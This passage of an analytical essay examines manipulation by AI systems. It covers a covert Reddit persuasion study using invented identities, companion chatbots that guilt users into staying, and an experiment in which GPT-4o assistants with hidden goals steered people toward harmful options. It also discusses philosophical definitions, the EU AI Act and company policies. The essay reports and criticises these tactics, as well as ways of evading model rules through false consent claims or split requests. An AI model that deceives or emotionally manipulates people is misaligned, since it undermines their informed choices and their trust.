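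It is still unclear who was responsible. The moderators said the university had given the principal investigator a formal warning but had described the risks to users as minimal. The university later said that the lead researcher had left before the study began and that none of its staff or students took part, according to Swissinfo's *How a fake news study tested ethical research boundaries*. The researchers apologized and decided not to publish. Low risk would not have excused the secrecy, because research participants are entitled to know about even small risks, as the bioethicist Samia Hurst argues in Horizons' *The Reddit moderators rightfully think of themselves as protectors* (2025).

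### What makes an influence manipulative

Philosophers define manipulation in several ways. For Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum, it means intentionally and covertly influencing someone's decision by exploiting a weakness in how she decides. The invented identities on Reddit fit this definition well, because people give extra weight to first-hand experience, and a reader can't correct for a claim to it that she doesn't know is false. The companion apps fit less well, since the pressure in "Please don't leave, I need you!" is obvious. The hidden part may be the company's interest in longer sessions, but a user who knows about that interest could still feel manipulated by the plea.

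Robert Noggle instead defines manipulation by what the manipulator tries to produce in someone, which can be a false belief, an emotion that doesn't suit the situation, or a desire out of proportion to its object. Assuming a chatbot can't be hurt, guilt about leaving it doesn't suit the situation, and trying to cause that guilt is manipulation even if the attempt fails. On Reddit, even the comments without an invented identity encouraged a false belief, because the ban on AI gave readers good reason to think a person was writing. A problem for Noggle's account is who decides which emotions suit a situation. In his original version the influencer decides, so a campaigner who sincerely but wrongly thinks voters should be terrified isn't manipulating them by trying to terrify them.

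Cass Sunstein calls an influence manipulative to the extent that it doesn't sufficiently engage people's capacity for reflection, so manipulation is a matter of degree. The farewell replies are highly manipulative by this definition, because they put social pressure on a person who has decided to leave without giving them a reason to reconsider. The Reddit comments are less so, since their readers had asked for arguments and had time to weigh them, though a false life story distorts that judgment. These assessments depend heavily on how much reflection counts as sufficient. A photograph of diseased lungs on a cigarette packet doesn't invite much deliberation either, and many people think it is justified.

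For Michael Klenk, a manipulator chooses a method because it works and doesn't care whether it helps the other person see good reasons. Manipulation in this sense needn't be hidden. It also needn't be planned, which helps with companion apps, a hard case for definitions based on intention. De Freitas and colleagues couldn't tell whether developers had asked for the farewell tactics or the chatbots had picked them up in training. A company that keeps the tactics because they lengthen sessions is indifferent in Klenk's sense either way. The Reddit team's contest among 16 drafts looks similar if the judge picked whatever seemed most persuasive. But American campaigns have long tested a dozen advertisements and run the winner, so either much ordinary campaigning is manipulative or indifference to reasons isn't enough to make it so.

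Klenk's view is also the most critical of emotional tailoring. A campaign that sends angry messages to one party's voters because its data show that anger sways them hasn't considered whether anger helps them understand the water pipe issue.

*A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues, 2024) separates harm done by the process of persuasion from harm done by its outcome. If a model gives someone sound reasons to eat better and she develops an eating disorder, an honest process has led to a harmful outcome. The process does harm when it exploits biases or misrepresents things in a way likely to damage someone's ability to decide for herself. This definition depends on how a text is likely to work, so it applies even if nobody intended to manipulate.

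They rank groups of techniques by how likely the process is to do harm. Deception and strategies such as guilt-tripping and fearmongering rank highest, and personalization ranks lowest. Telling someone who cares about speed that the train is faster doesn't impair her judgment. But personalization can make other techniques more dangerous, and they give the example of fearmongering aimed at a person prone to anxiety. On this ranking, the invented identities on Reddit were a much more serious problem than the tailoring. The weak point is the reference to biases and mental shortcuts, because people rely on shortcuts all the time. A party does nothing wrong by signing a leaflet, even if a voter uses the signature as a shortcut for deciding to trust it.

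### Emotions that fit the facts

Someone could accept any of these accounts and still approve of angry messages. If county officials knew for ten years that 6,000 homes had lead pipes and hid the test results, anger is a reasonable response. A calm leaflet might give voters a less accurate sense of what happened than an angry one. El-Sayed and colleagues also treat relevant emotion as part of rational thought.

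Suiting tone to the audience is also an old practice. Aristotle's *Rhetoric* explains how to arouse anger, fear and pity, and how young and old listeners differ. Some adaptation is necessary, because, as El-Sayed and colleagues point out, arguing in technical terms the audience can't follow isn't rational persuasion.

The defense covers emotions that the facts support, but not feelings carried over from an unrelated issue. In the experiments described earlier, anger about one thing made people expect other angering events, and a video about wildfires changed people's views on trade. A campaign that relied on this spillover would be using an emotion that was no guide to the issue it was campaigning on.

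If the facts about the pipes justify anger, they justify it for everyone, so a campaign that sends an angry message to one party and a hopeful one to the other is choosing its tone based on the reader. This can still be honest, because the situation may be both disgraceful and fixable, and a speaker has to emphasize something. It becomes dishonest when the messages can't both be right, for instance if the campaign tells one party that there is an emergency and the other that there is no need to worry. Readers of two private emails also can't compare them, whereas the crowd that Aristotle's speaker addressed all heard the same speech and could object to it.

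### Four messages about the same pipes

Suppose the county's Republican Party sends its supporters the angry version of the pipe message under its own name, with correct figures. The reader knows who is writing and what they want. She may not know that other voters got a gentler version, but she has what she needs to judge the case for new pipes. If officials are to blame because they ignored the problem, the anger fits and the message is ordinary political speech. If the county acted as soon as it found the pipes last month, "disgrace" is unfair, and the message is manipulative in Noggle's sense if the party knows that.

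Now a bot posts the same words while posing as "a Republican mom on Elm Street", who doesn't exist. A reader who trusts the post because she thinks a neighbor wrote it has been deceived, and she would probably discount it if she knew. This is manipulation on nearly every account above. It may not work, since having GPT-4 write as a partisan added almost nothing on average in the role-play experiment, but it is still an attempt to manipulate her.

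Appeals to fear are harder to judge because the same wording can be fair or manipulative, depending on the reader's situation and what the sender knows about it. A campaign might learn from a woman's posts that she worries constantly about her son's health, and write to her, truthfully, that lead in tap water can damage a child's brain. If her house has a lead pipe, she has good reason to be afraid, and a doctor might tell her the same thing. If the campaign knows that her house has copper pipes and leaves that out, it is causing a fear that the facts don't support. If it doesn't know or care which pipes she has, it is using her anxiety to influence her without regard to whether she has reason to be afraid, which fits Klenk's account of manipulation.

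The last message is a calm one-page summary sent to every household. The sender claims that replacing the pipes would cost $90 a month and take 20 years, and that engineers consider the old ones safe, knowing that all of this is false. The summary uses no emotional language or tailoring and encourages careful thought, but careful reasoning from false figures leads people to wrong conclusions. Some philosophers would call this lying and keep "manipulation" for other tricks, while El-Sayed and colleagues count deception as a kind of manipulation. Under either definition, it is worse than the honest angry appeal. Language models can produce a milder version by accident, since the instructions that made chatbots more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate.

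An auditor who scored these messages for anger and fear would flag the honest appeal but pass the false summary. To judge them properly, she would need to know who sent each message, whether it was true and what the sender knew about the reader.

### Hidden aims in a friendly tone

An experiment on AI assistants suggests that manipulation can be pleasant. Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, gave 233 people a GPT-4o assistant to help with imaginary decisions. Some chose products such as a fitness tracker, and others chose how to handle a problem such as a conflict with a friend. Each decision had one good option and three harmful ones, such as a cheap device with hidden subscription costs. People rated the options before and after talking with the assistant for at least ten turns.

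A neutral assistant tried to help. A manipulative one secretly aimed to steer the person toward a particular harmful option. A third had the same goal and a list of psychological tactics, such as guilt trips, charm and false urgency.

People moved to a harmful product in about 60 percent of cases with either manipulative assistant, and in 28 or 36 percent with the neutral one (the paper gives both figures). In the personal problems, they moved to a harmful option in about 42 percent of cases with either manipulative assistant and 13 percent with the neutral one. These figures include people who switched from one harmful option to another, so they overstate how often the assistants talked people out of the good choice.

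The list of tactics made no clear difference to these rates. But both manipulative assistants also had instructions to consider the weaknesses associated with each person's personality, so this doesn't show that a hidden goal alone is enough to cause harm. The neutral assistant knew people's personalities too, so the harm didn't come from having that information.

Someone who judged the manipulative assistants by their tone would have trusted them. The assistant with the list mostly avoided provoking unpleasant emotions. On personal problems, 46 percent of its replies tried to make the person feel good and only 5 percent were guilt trips. Between 76 and 87 percent of people who had a manipulative assistant called it helpful.

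The stakes were imaginary, the products had no brand names, and people knew they were in a study, so the size of the effect may not carry over to real purchases or votes.

### What the EU's AI Act prohibits

Article 5(1)(a) of the AI Act, which has applied since February 2025, bans some manipulative AI systems. A system breaks the rule only if it meets every element of the article. The table applies these elements to a companion's plea to stay and to the bot on Elm Street.

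| Element | Companion's plea | Bot posing as a neighbor |
|---|---|---|
| Uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques | Probably | Yes |
| Aims at or results in materially distorting behavior, by appreciably impairing people's ability to make an informed decision | Arguable, because the user can see the pressure | Arguable, because the facts are true but the source is false |
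| Causes a decision that people would not otherwise have made | Yes for some, judging by the experiment | Hard to show for any voter |
| Causes significant harm, or is reasonably likely to | Not by costing someone a minute, but perhaps over months | Doubtful |

De Freitas and colleagues argue that the farewell tactics match the Act's description of manipulative techniques. They may be right, but the technique is only one element of a violation. Harm is the hardest element to establish, especially in politics. The Act's preamble describes harm mainly as damage to people's physical or psychological health or financial interests. A vote for new water pipes isn't damage of that kind, even if a bot obtained it by deception.

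The honest angry appeal would not meet the ban's first element. The frightening message to the anxious mother might meet every element if it caused her serious distress. The calm false summary is deceptive, but the ban covers AI systems, so it wouldn't apply if a person had written the leaflet. The ban best fits Sabour and colleagues' shopping assistants, because an assistant that secretly pushes people toward hidden fees costs them money. The ban doesn't require proof that the company meant to cause the harm.

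In politics, the EU's advertising rules do more than this ban because they restrict the use of personal data whether or not anyone is harmed.

### What AI companies allow

El-Sayed and colleagues found in 2024 that AI companies mostly tried to prevent harmful outcomes, such as self-harm, and paid less attention to how their models persuade. Companies have since written rules about methods of persuasion too, but those rules differ in what they allow.

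OpenAI's usage policies, as revised in October 2025, forbid using its services for political campaigning, or to manipulate people or exploit their vulnerabilities. In 2025, its Model Spec, a document on how its models should behave, allowed them to write persuasive political text for a broad audience, but not text that exploited the characteristics of a particular person or group. Under that rule, a model could write the angry pipe message for the whole county, but might have to refuse a version built around what angers Republicans, even if every word was true.

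Anthropic relaxed a broad ban on campaign material in September 2025 but kept its prohibitions on deception and voter targeting. Its January 2026 constitution for its Claude models comes closer to Noggle's view. It allows Claude to appeal to people's emotions when the appeal is accurate and relevant, and rules out techniques that exploit psychological weaknesses. This standard covers how Claude influences the people it talks to, not what it may write for a campaign to send to others.

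Some companies also test whether a model is dangerously good at manipulation. Google DeepMind added manipulation to its safety framework in September 2025, with a threshold of severe harm on a large scale. A county leaflet would fall far below that threshold. OpenAI had removed persuasion from its list of tracked risks in April 2025.

All rules about what a model may write share a practical weakness, because the model has only the information the user gives it. 404 Media reports that the Reddit team told the model, in its instructions for profiling users, that those users had given informed consent, although none of them had. A campaign could get around the rules without lying by requesting an angry leaflet and a hopeful one separately, never mentioning a party, and later matching them to voters in its own mailing software.
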